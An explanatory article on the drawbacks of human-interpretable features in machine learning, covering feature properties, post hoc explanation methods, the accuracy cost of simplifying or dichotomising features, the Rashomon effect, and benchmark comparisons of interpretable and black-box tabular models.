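# The drawbacks of human-interpretable features: lost accuracy and misleading simplicity

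## What makes a feature interpretable, and what drawbacks have been raised?

In machine learning, a feature is a quantity that a model uses to make a prediction. Someone may have measured it directly (a person's age, a household's income), a programmer may have computed it from other data, or the model may have learned it during training. A feature is interpretable when its intended users can read, understand and reason about it. Many developers and users prefer such features because explanations of predictions usually cite features, and an explanation can be no clearer than the features it cites. For example, a loan applicant can understand being refused because of low income, but not because of "x12".

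Critics allege that preferring interpretable features makes predictions worse, keeps models from finding unexpected patterns, gives people false confidence in explanations, and can harm fairness or privacy. Defenders reply that these drawbacks are small or that careful design avoids them. Part of the disagreement comes from loosely defined terms, so it helps to define them first.

Most of the models in this debate come from supervised learning, in which a developer gives an algorithm many pairs of inputs and known outputs. The algorithm produces a model that predicts the output, called the target, for new inputs. The developer usually splits the data at random into training data, used to fit the model, and test data, used to measure its errors. Good test results can still be misleading. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a collection of images in which the only orange objects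 are basketballs. A classifier can learn to call every orange thing a basketball and still score well on the test images.

A common teaching example is the California Housing Dataset. Each row describes one block of houses, the target is the median house price on the block, and the features include median income, latitude, longitude and proximity to the ocean. A decision tree predicts the price by asking a chain of yes-or-no questions. If the questions concern income and location, a reader can follow the chain and compare it with what they know about California. MIT's *Interpretability in Data-Centric ML*, a university lecture, shows a tree for the same task with one change. Its developers first ran a principal component analysis, which replaces the original columns with a smaller number of weighted sums. If x₁ to x_d are the original columns, usually rescaled, the first component is

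z₁ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

The analysis chooses the weights (with squares that sum to one) so that z₁ varies as much as possible from block to block, and each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as it can. It doesn't use house prices to choose the weights. Each component may combine income, latitude and all the other features. The tree's splits are still yes-or-no questions, but they now take a form like "is component 2 greater than 0.7?", and a reader can follow every branch to its end without learning why houses cost more in one block than in another.

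That tree is still an interpretable model in the usual sense, because a person can directly follow how it gets from features to a prediction, which isn't possible with a black-box model such as a large neural network. But the tree's features are not interpretable. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, conclude from projects in five fields that models are only as interpretable as their features. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* makes a related point about linear models, which many people regard as the standard example of transparency. If a linear model's inputs are heavily engineered, its individual parts no longer have an intuitive meaning.

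People often use post hoc explanations for black-box models. These are descriptions of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches what the model computes.

### The properties of an interpretable feature

Zytek and her colleagues worked with child-welfare screeners, online educators, security analysts, hospital clinicians and satellite operators. In the child-welfare project, the screeners saw risk scores from a linear model with more than 400 features. People had made all the features by hand and worded them in plain English, which would satisfy most definitions of "interpretable". But the features caused more confusion and distrust than the model did. Screeners had trouble understanding phrases such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". The team concluded that the word "interpretable" covers too much, and split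 it into separate properties.

A feature is *readable* if users can tell from its name what it refers to, as with "age" but not "x12". A *human-worded* feature is also phrased the way its users would phrase it, such as "gender: male" rather than "gender is male: TRUE". An *understandable* feature refers to a real-world quantity that users can reason about. The logarithm of humidity is readable to anyone who knows the word "logarithm", but few people can say whether a given value is high.

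A feature is *meaningful* when users have reason to believe that it relates to the target. One child-welfare expert saw that missing birth dates for two parents had significantly lowered a child's risk score. The expert understood the feature but could not imagine how missing birth dates would protect anyone.

Experts also build composite features, which Zytek and colleagues call "abstract concepts", out of other features. "Participation" in an online course, for instance, may combine hours of video watched with homework attempts. The last two properties concern where a feature's values come from. Users can connect a *trackable* feature to the raw data behind it, and can tell whether a value is a real measurement or an estimate that fills a gap. They can recompute a *simulatable* feature themselves. "Test grade over time" is trackable because it clearly comes from test grades, but it is not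 simulatable, because the name could mean either the slope of a trend line or the gap between the latest grade and the average.

Whether a feature is *predictive* is a separate matter. A predictive feature correlates with the target, and that is a fact about the data, whatever anyone makes of the feature's name. Zytek and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary model that predicts a car's maximum speed:

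| Property | Quality | Horsepower | Colour | Normalised horsepower | Colour is blue | x12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Human-worded | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Understandable | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Meaningful | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Composite | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Predictive | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

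In a hypothetical model that predicts a car's speed, the car's colour is easy to understand but carries no information about speed, while a feature called x12 predicts speed well but means nothing to a reader. A developer who insists on readable features must give up x12 and any accuracy it added. This is the simplest form of the worry about accuracy, but the example cannot show how often real datasets contain a feature like x12 with no readable substitute.

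"Quality" passes every test in the table, but Zytek and colleagues class it as neither trackable nor simulatable, because the name does not show which measurements went into it. The properties can therefore conflict, since a feature that is easy to understand at a glance may be hard to check.

Whether a feature is interpretable also depends on the user. Zewe (2022), in *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models*, reports that education researchers wanted related measures grouped under terms such as "participation". By contrast, clinicians in a heart-surgery project did not understand how the model's heart-rate trend was derived and asked to see how it related to the original values.

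When Zytek and colleagues wrote, hardly anyone had tried to measure how interpretable features are. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a questionnaire, tested on 1,440 people with features from medicine, lending and hiring. It asks users whether they feel they understand what a feature means and how it might relate to the outcome, so it measures perceived understanding, which may differ from actual understanding. In a follow-up, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026), Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues found average scores between 2.94 and 4.52 on a five-point scale across two datasets, and they suggest that people may have overrated their own understanding. "Hearing (right)" scored comparatively low, perhaps because of its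 unit of measurement, though few developers would have guessed this from the name. *xMICD* (2026), a study of how to represent medical diagnosis codes, notes that no metric is widely accepted and grades five of the properties above as present, partly present or absent.

### What the model uses and what the user sees

The features a model computes with often differ from those in an explanation. Many models cannot accept categories such as "near the bay", so developers turn each category into its own column of zeros and ones. They also rescale numbers because some models learn better that way. Zytek and colleagues call the resulting format the "model-ready feature space" and distinguish it from the "interpretable feature space", which suits a person making a decision.

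Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023) show in *Pyreal* how much model-ready and readable features can differ on the housing data. One block's median income is 1.23 in the model-ready version and $34,231 in the readable one. Latitude and longitude become "San Bruno", and a value of 1.00 in the column "ocean_prox_nearbay" becomes a statement that the block is near the bay. Their software, also called Pyreal, runs the explanation method on data in the format the method needs, then reverses the transformations that made the features hard to read and adds new ones that make them easier to read.

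Some of these translations lose no information. Multiplying a standardised income by the standard deviation and adding the mean, for example, recovers the income in dollars. But replacing coordinates with a town's name loses the position within the town. Two blocks in San Bruno could then receive different predictions because of their locations, while the explanation shows the same location for both.

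Other methods go further and describe the model in terms of features it never used. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced *LIME*, a widely used method that explains a single prediction. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, records the black-box model's prediction for each, and fits a simple model, usually linear, to those predictions. The simple model's largest coefficients become the explanation. For text, its features may be the presence or absence of particular words, even if the classifier uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that encode how words are used. For tables of numbers, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) explains that LIME divides each numerical feature into intervals and reports which ones matter, such as feature 3 being between 1.5 and 7.8.

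In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) derived LIME's coefficients for the case where the model being explained is linear. The coefficients are proportional to the model's gradient (the rate at which its prediction changes with each feature), so LIME does pick up the features that matter. But they also showed that poor parameter settings can make LIME miss important features, even in this simple case.

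### Restricting inputs, restricting the model, describing it afterwards

People who argue about interpretability often conflate three decisions that a developer can make separately. The first is to restrict the inputs. In the housing example, a developer might ban principal components and admit only features such as income and location, but the model that uses them could still be an enormous neural network. The second is to restrict the form of the model, for instance to a short decision tree or a linear formula. As the MIT lecture's tree shows, this does not guarantee that the inputs are interpretable. The third is to describe the finished model in simpler terms, without restricting its inputs or its form.

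Real projects mix these choices. Rossberg and colleagues' 2026 study included a dataset of 24 features for predicting whether a patient smokes. The researchers shortlisted the eight most informative features and kept the five that survey participants had rated most understandable. Selecting on informativeness alone would have given them two blood measurements, Gtp and serum creatinine, instead of age and weight. They then trained a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees in a way nobody can follow directly, and explained its predictions with SHAP, a method that credits each feature with a share of the prediction. They had restricted the model's inputs but not its form, and explained it afterwards. By contrast, according to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the credit-scoring company FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression, a simple weighted formula,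 and cites interpretability as a reason.

When a short tree is less accurate than a neural network on the same readable columns, the gap measures the accuracy lost by using a simpler form of model, but not the accuracy the network would lose if a developer removed x12.

### How often researchers mention drawbacks

Zytek and colleagues also searched papers published from 2015 onwards in 19 leading conferences and journals in machine learning, human-computer interaction, computer vision and data visualisation. They found 106 that mentioned machine learning and used the phrase "interpretable features" or a close equivalent, such as "understandable features". That was less than 1% of the 13,104 papers from the same venues and years that mentioned machine learning and features in any context.

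The team sorted the 106 papers into overlapping categories. Forty-seven asserted that interpretable features are important, and 49 proposed a way to produce them, though only 18 of those 49 concretely defined what they were producing. Thirty of the 106 papers gave at least a brief definition of interpretability or a way to quantify it. Seven of these 30 treated features as interpretable because humans had selected or engineered them, or because they resembled features that humans would select. Only one paper measured interpretability directly with users, by asking 35 people to calculate a feature's value on new data from a definition and a formula.

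Two papers raised drawbacks, and both were about privacy.

That last number may understate how many researchers see drawbacks, because the review counted only explicit remarks in papers that used the phrase "interpretable features". Researchers who use the phrase are likely to favour such features, and those with doubts may use other words. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, for example, warns about giving up predictive power but argues mainly in terms of "transparency" and "post hoc" interpretation. Rossberg and colleagues (2025) describe the supposed trade-off between explainability and accuracy as a recurring topic in the literature, so it seems unlikely that only two papers have ever raised a problem. The count doesn't measure how large the drawbacks are, but it does support the narrower conclusion that, among papers that used the phrase, praise was common, definitions were scarce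 and discussion of drawbacks was almost absent.

The review is also from 2022, and the phrase has since spread. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) applies it to features that researchers extracted from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, with tools that had to handle millions of features at a time. Some papers in the review did try to interpret features inside neural networks, but its taxonomy is about features that are columns in a table.

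### The alleged drawbacks

Zytek and colleagues favour interpretable features but name five risks. Explanations that use features other than the model's own may be less faithful to the model. Composite features and intervals can hide patterns that the model uses, sometimes deliberately, as when a developer folds race into "socioeconomic factors". Forcing features to be interpretable may reduce the model's performance. A model limited to features that people already find meaningful cannot discover unsuspected relationships, some of which might be scientifically valuable. Readable features can also expose sensitive information. The researchers make these arguments in a single paragraph and don't measure any of the risks.

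*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* warns that explanations designed to satisfy their audience may be plausible but wrong, and notes that people can manipulate the known inputs to a credit score. Rossberg and colleagues raise the possibility that people overestimate how well they understand a feature, which suggests that a familiar name may make users more confident than they should be.

These objections apply to different decisions. Restricting a model's inputs or form can lead to lower accuracy and missed discoveries. A post hoc description causes neither, because it leaves the model unchanged, but it may have low fidelity. A composite feature such as "neighbourhood quality" can cause problems in both cases. If a developer feeds it to the housing model in place of the measurements behind it, the model loses whatever detail the formula discards. If the developer uses it only in the explanation,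 the model still uses that detail, but the reader cannot see it.

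## Must interpretable features cost accuracy?

A short proof shows that discarding detail, as a composite feature like "neighbourhood quality" does, can never reduce the lowest possible error a model could achieve. X stands for all the original measurements, and T(X) is a simplified feature computed from them, such as a score, a rounded number or a category.

1. Take any prediction rule g that uses only the simplified feature. For each case it works out T(X) and then outputs g(T(X)).
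2. The whole calculation starts from X, so it is also a rule on X.
3. The rules on X therefore include every rule on T(X), along with many others.
4. The lowest error in a collection of rules cannot be higher than the lowest error in one part of it. So the best error from T(X) is never lower than the best error from X.

The proof assumes that the developer can use any rule, however complicated, and has unlimited data to find the best one. Even then, the lowest achievable error is usually above zero, because people with identical measurements can have different outcomes.

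The two best errors are equal when T(X) keeps everything in X that bears on the target Y, that is, when P(Y | T(X)) = P(Y | X). *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) applies the same equality to one case at a time to define which inputs are relevant to a prediction. Converting an income from dollars to euros satisfies the equality because the conversion can be reversed. Dropping a column also satisfies it if that column adds no information about Y beyond what the remaining columns provide. For some measures of error, a weaker condition is enough.

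### A four-level example

Suppose a medical test sorts people into four equally common risk levels, with outcome probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The best yes-or-no rule predicts "no" for the lower two levels and "yes" for the upper two. It is right for 90%, 60%, 60% and 90% of the people in them, or 75% overall. If a developer simplifies the feature by merging the lower two levels into "low" and the upper two into "high", the best rule makes the same predictions, so accuracy stays at 75%.

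The predicted probabilities do get worse. The Brier score measures their quality as the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (coded 0 or 1), so lower is better. If the prediction equals the true probability p, the expected squared difference is p(1 − p). With four levels, the score is (0.09 + 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.09) / 4 = 0.165. With two pairs, the best available predictions are 0.25 and 0.75, and the score rises to 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The increase of 0.0225 equals 0.15 squared, because each person's predicted probability is now 0.15 away from the true probability for their level.

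Cutting after the third level is worse, with accuracy falling to 70%. The lowest three levels then have an average probability of about 0.37, so the rule predicts "no" for people in the third level, even though 60% of them have the outcome.

A third measure, the c-index, shows how well a model ranks people by risk. In its simplest form, it is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5.

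| Feature | Accuracy | Brier score | c-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four levels | 75% | 0.165 | 0.825 |
| Two pairs | 75% | 0.1875 | 0.75 |
| Cut after the third level | 70% | 0.197 | 0.70 |

So the loss from simplifying depends on where the developer splits the levels and what the predictions are for. Someone who only needs to know which outcome is more likely loses nothing by using the two pairs. But a doctor who treats everyone with a risk above 30% would miss the whole second level, because the merged feature gives its members a 25% risk when their actual risk is 40%.

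### Splitting continuous measurements

Medical researchers often make this kind of cut, turning an age or a blood pressure into "high" or "low". According to *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms*, non-statisticians often favour this because the results seem easier to interpret. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, report that splitting a measurement at its median reduces a study's power to detect a relationship as much as discarding a third of the data would. They also cite their earlier analysis, with Willi Sauerbrei, of patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease. A carefully developed model that used bilirubin level as a continuous number explained 31% more of the variability in the data than a model that split it at the median. They add that the loss can be quite small with four or five groups instead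 of two.

Collins, Ogundimu and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the impact of different approaches for handling continuous predictors*, measured the loss using British general-practice records. They fitted models to patients in England to predict a person's ten-year risk of hip fracture or cardiovascular disease, then tested the models on patients in Scotland. They repeated this with 200 random samples of each size, where size was set by the number of "events", meaning people who had the fracture or disease. The table gives the average c-index for the Scottish patients.

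| Form of the continuous measurements | Hip fracture, 2,000 events | Cardiovascular, 2,000 events | Cardiovascular, 25 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, straight-line effect | 0.888 | 0.814 | 0.792 |
| Numbers, curved effect (splines) | 0.888 | 0.816 | 0.771 |
| Five equal groups | 0.875 | 0.806 | 0.742 |
| Three equal groups | 0.839 | 0.788 | 0.748 |
| Two groups, split at the median | 0.786 | 0.760 | 0.730 |

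With 2,000 events, the median split lowered the c-index by about 0.10 for hip fracture and 0.05 for cardiovascular disease. Most of the hip-fracture loss came from age, since splitting age alone lowered the c-index to 0.798. Collins and colleagues also estimated that doctors using the straight-line model would identify a net 5 to 10 more cardiovascular cases per 1,000 patients than with the median split, if they set the threshold for high risk between 9% and 20%.

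These losses are substantial, but interpretable features don't have to cause them. Accuracy fell because the split discarded detail. "Age in years" keeps that detail and is at least as easy to understand as "older than the median", and the model that used it as a plain number did about as well as the one with splines. For users who need something simple at the bedside, Collins and colleagues recommend keeping the numbers during fitting and turning the finished model into a points system.

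Many researchers still split continuous measurements into categories. Ma, Dhiman and colleagues (2023), in *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression*, reviewed 118 studies published in July 2020 and found that 67 did this, 40 of them with just two categories.

### Why simpler features can win on limited data

The proof compares the best possible rules, but a developer has to estimate a rule from a finite sample. A model with many adjustable numbers can overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns in its training data that do not recur in new cases.

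The standard way to analyse this is the bias-variance decomposition. Suppose the target equals f(x) plus random noise with variance σ². Imagine that a developer draws many training samples of the same size and fits a model f̂ to each. On a new case with measurements x, the expected squared error is

σ² + (average of f̂(x) − f(x))² + variance of f̂(x)

No model can remove the noise. The middle term, the squared bias, is the error that remains after averaging the predictions over all the samples. The variance is how much the prediction changes from one sample to another. A simplified feature often raises the bias because it hides differences between cases, but it can lower the variance because the developer estimates each number from more data.

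Both effects appear in the four-level example. Say the developer has n people, spread evenly over the levels, and estimates each level's probability from the share of its members who had the outcome. Each estimate rests on n/4 people, and its random error adds an average of 0.66/n to the Brier score. With two pairs, each estimate rests on n/2 people, and the addition is only 0.33/n. The expected scores on new people are

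- four levels: 0.165 + 0.66/n
- two pairs: 0.1875 + 0.33/n

With 12 people, the pairs do better (0.215 against 0.220). With 16 people, the four levels are slightly ahead (0.206 against 0.208), and their lead grows with more data. The crossover at about 15 people hardly matters for a single feature. But if a developer had ten such features and estimated a separate probability for every combination, two levels each would give 1,024 combinations, while four levels each would give 1,048,576, which few datasets could fill.

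Collins and colleagues' results contain the same kind of crossover. Five groups beat three when the cardiovascular models were fitted to 2,000 events, but three narrowly beat five when they were fitted to 25. Splines were very slightly better than straight lines in the large samples and clearly worse in the smallest ones. Small samples are common in practice. In the studies Ma and colleagues reviewed, the median was only four events for each number the researchers had to estimate.

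*Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a case study from a coronary care unit, argues that when few patients have the outcome, models of continuous measurements can become unstable and may rest on assumptions about the shape of a relationship that the data cannot support. Two-way splits at cut-offs that clinicians fix in advance may then be a reasonable compromise. The poor performance of splines in small samples gives this some support. But the median split performed worse than the straight-line model at every sample size, including 25 events. Both cardiovascular models had seven numbers to estimate, so the split discarded detail without making the model simpler to estimate. However, Collins and colleagues cut at medians rather than clinical thresholds, so their study doesn't test the proposal directly.

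How a developer chooses the simplification also matters. Collins and colleagues tried "optimal" cut-points, which they found by searching the training data for the split with the strongest statistical link to the outcome. With 25 cardiovascular events, the search overfitted, and the models' c-index fell from 0.838 on the training data to 0.724 on the Scottish patients, slightly below that of the median split.

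Overfitting is therefore a reason to estimate fewer numbers, and readable features are only one way to do that. Principal components also reduce the number of inputs, but they aren't readable. Penalised regression pulls the weights towards zero during fitting, which lowers the variance without removing any feature by hand. Readable features have a distinct advantage when they let an expert use knowledge from outside the dataset, for instance to choose a cut-off or reject a column that could not plausibly matter.

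A shorter list of inputs can also help after training, because staff have fewer entries to get wrong. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that needs more than 130 entries and that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. If staff independently mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. Many of these mistakes will not change the decision, but a test on carefully checked data would not reveal the ones that do.

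### When many models are almost equally accurate

Rudin goes further and calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability must trade off, though the idea is popular. Leblanc and Germain (2024), in *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, reproduce eight published diagrams of the trade-off and argue that it has never been rigorously established. Rudin objects to a similar diagram from DARPA, the US military research agency, because nobody had generated it from data.

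Rudin's evidence includes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team improved performance more by interpreting the results, correcting problems in the data and building better features. The most accurate models they found used a small number of meaningful features. This is compatible with the proof, which compares X with a simplified version of the same X, because the New York team had changed X itself. But it shows how a readable model can lead to better predictions over a project, even if it would have been no more accurate on the original data.

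Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect accurate interpretable models in many fields. The statistician Leo Breiman had noticed that a dataset often supports many different models of nearly equal accuracy. He named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class of models F as

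{ f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }

Here L̂ is the error on the training data, f̂ is the model in F with the lowest such error, and θ is the extra error the developer will tolerate. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in F that belong to the set.

The informal argument is that limited data cannot single out one best model, so the Rashomon set may be large. A large and varied set probably includes some models that simple ones can approximate well, so it may contain those simple models too. Rudin presents this as a theory. She suspects that large Rashomon sets are common, since different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data.

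Semenova and colleagues give two formal versions. In the first, a large class contains 100,000 models and 1% of them are good, meaning that their true error is within some margin γ of the best. Someone draws a smaller class from it at random. If the smaller class has 526 models, the chance that it misses every good one is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or half a percent. If only 0.1% of the models are good, the smaller class needs 5,156. Once it contains a good model, then with probability at least 1 − ε,

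L̂(f̂₁) ≤ L(f₂*) + γ + b√(log(1/ε) / 2n)

The left side is the lowest training error in the smaller class. L(f₂*) is the lowest true error in the large class, b is the largest possible loss on one case, and n is the number of training cases. With plenty of data, the last term becomes negligible, and using the smaller class adds at most γ to the error.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the random draw is artificial. People choose interpretable models because they can read them, and those models might all lie in a part of the large class where predictions are poor.

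Their second version replaces the draw with two assumptions. The loss must change by at most K per unit of distance between models, and every good complex model must have a simple model within a distance δ of it. The simple model's loss is then at most Kδ higher than the complex model's. Under these assumptions, a large Rashomon set contains many simple models.

This argument depends mainly on a simple model existing nearby, and "simple" need not mean readable. Semenova and colleagues cite results on approximating smooth functions by step functions, which, like decision trees, give one constant answer in each region. With N regions and d inputs, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), so with ten inputs, halving it takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many regions. A tree with thousands of leaves may belong to a mathematically simpler class than a neural network, but nobody could follow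 it as a whole. Semenova and colleagues also accept that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

Semenova and colleagues have some evidence that simpler classes are often good enough. On 52 public datasets, they let decision trees grow deeper or polynomial formulas become more complicated. In every case, the training error fell at first and then levelled off as the Rashomon ratio began to shrink, so extra complexity gained little beyond that point. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) found on 19 datasets that the ratio falls as models become more complex, and argues that developers who merely suspect noise in their data can expect simpler models to do well. A high ratio alone does not show that a simple class is accurate, though, because Semenova and colleagues' definition compares models with the best one in the same class. A class of very short trees could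 have a high ratio because all of them are about equally bad.

The theory also offers little guidance on choosing features. In the four-level example, no rule based on the two pairs can have an expected Brier score below 0.1875, while the best rule on all four levels reaches 0.165. If the developer tolerates an extra error of 0.01, no pair-based rule qualifies, however many other good rules exist. The best pair-based rule does qualify, even with no tolerance, if the developer measures accuracy instead.

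Rudin's claim about equal performance mainly concerns structured data that already has "naturally meaningful features". For such data, Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard algorithms as an easy check. If they perform about equally well, a search for an interpretable model is probably worthwhile. But the check covers only the features the algorithms receive, so it cannot show how much accuracy a developer lost by removing a column like x12.

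## How much accuracy is lost on tabular data, and when is a loss acceptable?

Rudin limits her claim of equal performance to data that has meaningful features and that a developer has already preprocessed. On such data, she writes, complex classifiers such as neural networks and boosted trees often do not perform significantly better than simple ones such as logistic regression.

The conditions matter because preprocessing can capture patterns that a complex model would otherwise have to learn. Suppose a bank has a list of every payment each customer has made. A neural network might learn from this list that late payments predict default. If an analyst adds a column that counts each customer's late payments in the last year, logistic regression can use the same pattern with a single weight.

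*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) reports that some researchers think accuracy and explainability are inversely related, while others think the two rarely conflict in practice. Benchmarks can test which view is right, but nearly all of them take a dataset's columns as given, so they don't measure how much accuracy is lost by deleting a column like x12.

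### An early attempt to close the gap

Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Lifting Interpretability-Performance Trade-off via Automated Feature Engineering*, tried to automate the analyst's work. Their method, SAFE, first fits a black-box model. For each numerical feature, it calculates how the model's average prediction changes as that feature varies, and cuts the feature into intervals where the curve changes. On a credit dataset, for example, it divided age into three groups, cut at 28 and 44. SAFE also merges categories that get similar predictions, then fits a logistic regression to the resulting yes-or-no features.

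SAFE was tested on 30 public datasets with yes-or-no targets. The table shows the AUC, which equals the c-index for such targets, on eight of them. The SAFE column gives results using features taken from the boosted trees. The support vector machine is also a black-box model, but unlike these boosted trees, it can respond to combinations of features.

| Dataset | Logistic regression, original columns | Logistic regression, SAFE features | Tuned boosted trees | Support vector machine |
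|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Diabetes | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Blood donation | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Electricity prices | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Eyes open or shut, from EEG | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Handwritten digits ("gina") | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Scene | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| First "monks" problem | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

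Much of this fits Rudin's condition. Plain logistic regression did about as well as the black-box models on credit, diabetes and blood donation, where people chose the columns because they meant something, but it was far behind on electrode readings and pixels. Electricity prices are an exception, since columns such as price and demand are readable, yet logistic regression scored 0.75 and boosted trees 0.92. SAFE recovered more than half of that difference.

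The last two rows show different ways to lose accuracy. On the scene dataset, logistic regression scored 0.96 with the original columns and 0.77 with SAFE's, so the loss came from cutting up the features, much as it did with the median splits of age and blood pressure. The monks problem is an artificial puzzle whose answer depends partly on whether two attributes match, which SAFE cannot express because it transforms one feature at a time. A column recording whether the two attributes match would be easy to read and would let a simple model solve the puzzle. A large gap can therefore mean that the data lacks a readable feature that someone could still build.

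In Gosiewska and Biecek's results, the SAFE model had a lower AUC than the tuned boosted trees on 22 of the 30 datasets and the same AUC, to two decimal places, on the other eight. The median loss was 0.01, but a few large losses, like the one on the scene dataset, raised the average to almost 0.04. They report no significant overall fall in AUC from using SAFE, but their statistical test does not pair scores by dataset. The datasets range from nearly unpredictable to trivially easy, and that variation can hide a small but consistent loss.

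The boosted trees also had only one split each, so their sum was a sum of single-feature effects, which many researchers would call interpretable. Deeper trees might have widened the gap.

### Sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets

Interpretable methods have improved since then. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared nine methods on 137 regression datasets, where the target is a number, and seven methods on 79 datasets with yes-or-no targets. They excluded synthetic datasets because a formula-finding method might have an unfair advantage on data that came from a formula. They tuned every method separately on each dataset, within limits meant to keep the models readable, such as a maximum of six levels for decision trees.

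For regression, the best method was the explainable boosting machine, or EBM. Its basic form is

prediction = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Each f is a curve that the algorithm learns for one feature, so a reader can look at one graph of how the prediction changes with age, another for income, and so on. An EBM can also include terms for pairs of features. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, ranked below the EBM, but the difference in their scores was not statistically significant. Ordinary linear regression was in the lowest group.

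On the yes-or-no targets, the EBM had only a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did poorly. The other methods' results overlapped so much that Billa and colleagues found no stable order among them. They also tried using a dataset's properties, such as its size and the overlap between its classes, to predict which of two methods would do better. This worked for regression but rarely beat a trivial guess for classification, so a developer with a yes-or-no target has to try several methods.

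The researchers then made the test data differ from the training data. For regression, they held out a quarter of the target's range, so a model might train on cheap and mid-priced houses and then have to price expensive ones. The EBM, symbolic regression and a related neural additive method still ranked highest. Decision trees and polynomial regression fell in the ranking, while LASSO, a linear method that removes weak features, held up better. For classification, they changed the proportion of positive cases by up to a factor of two, and the rankings still overlapped heavily. Decision trees are among the easiest models to read, so a readable model won't necessarily perform well when the data changes.

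In one result, simplicity seems to have directly reduced accuracy. Symbolic regression did very well on small datasets, but its performance relative to the other methods declined as the number of cases grew. Longer training did not help, and the formulas stayed very short even when there was enough data to support longer ones. Billa and colleagues suspect that the method's bias toward short formulas kept it from capturing finer patterns, which would be another example of the bias-variance trade-off.

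Because the comparison included no black-box models, it doesn't show how much accuracy any of the interpretable methods loses. A developer can still use it to choose which interpretable method to try first.

### Tabular foundation models

For years, boosted trees such as CatBoost were the leading black-box models for tabular data. Tabular foundation models now compete with them. Developers pretrain a large neural network on a huge number of tables, often synthetic ones, so that it learns to predict from tables in general. For a new problem, they give the network the labelled rows and the new case, and it makes a prediction without further training. TabPFN, an early tabular foundation model, handled up to 1,000 rows, while the later TabICL can handle up to 500,000.

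*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compares both kinds of black box with interpretable models. The table shows their average accuracy on four collections of classification datasets.

| Collection | Datasets | Logistic regression | EBM | CatBoost | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 76.4% | 84.0% | 84.9% | 87.2% |
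| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 80.6% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| TALENT | 181 | 73.8% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 78.0% | 82.5% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

If every dataset counts equally, the EBM is about 1.1 percentage points behind CatBoost and 3.5 points behind TabICLv2, a foundation model. Rudin's view therefore holds up fairly well when the EBM is compared with boosted trees, where the gap is practically zero on two of the four collections, but less well when it is compared with foundation models. The differences are larger on 119 regression datasets, where the EBM's typical error was 60% of the target's standard deviation, against 54% for CatBoost and 48% for TabICLv2.

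Several choices in the study probably exaggerate the classification gap. Eisenberg and colleagues did not tune the EBM or let it use pairs of features. Billa and colleagues blame the lack of pairs for an earlier study in which the EBM did worse than in theirs. CatBoost also ran with fixed settings, however, so these limits matter more when comparing the EBM with TabICLv2 than with boosted trees. Eisenberg and colleagues also turned categories into numbered codes, which put logistic regression at a disadvantage. A column of towns might become 1, 2, 3, and a linear model would treat town 3 as having three times as much of something as town 1. Giving each town its own column would have avoided this. Some of the 8.5 points that separate logistic regression from TabICLv2 therefore reflect poor features, which Rudin's condition about preprocessing is meant to exclude.

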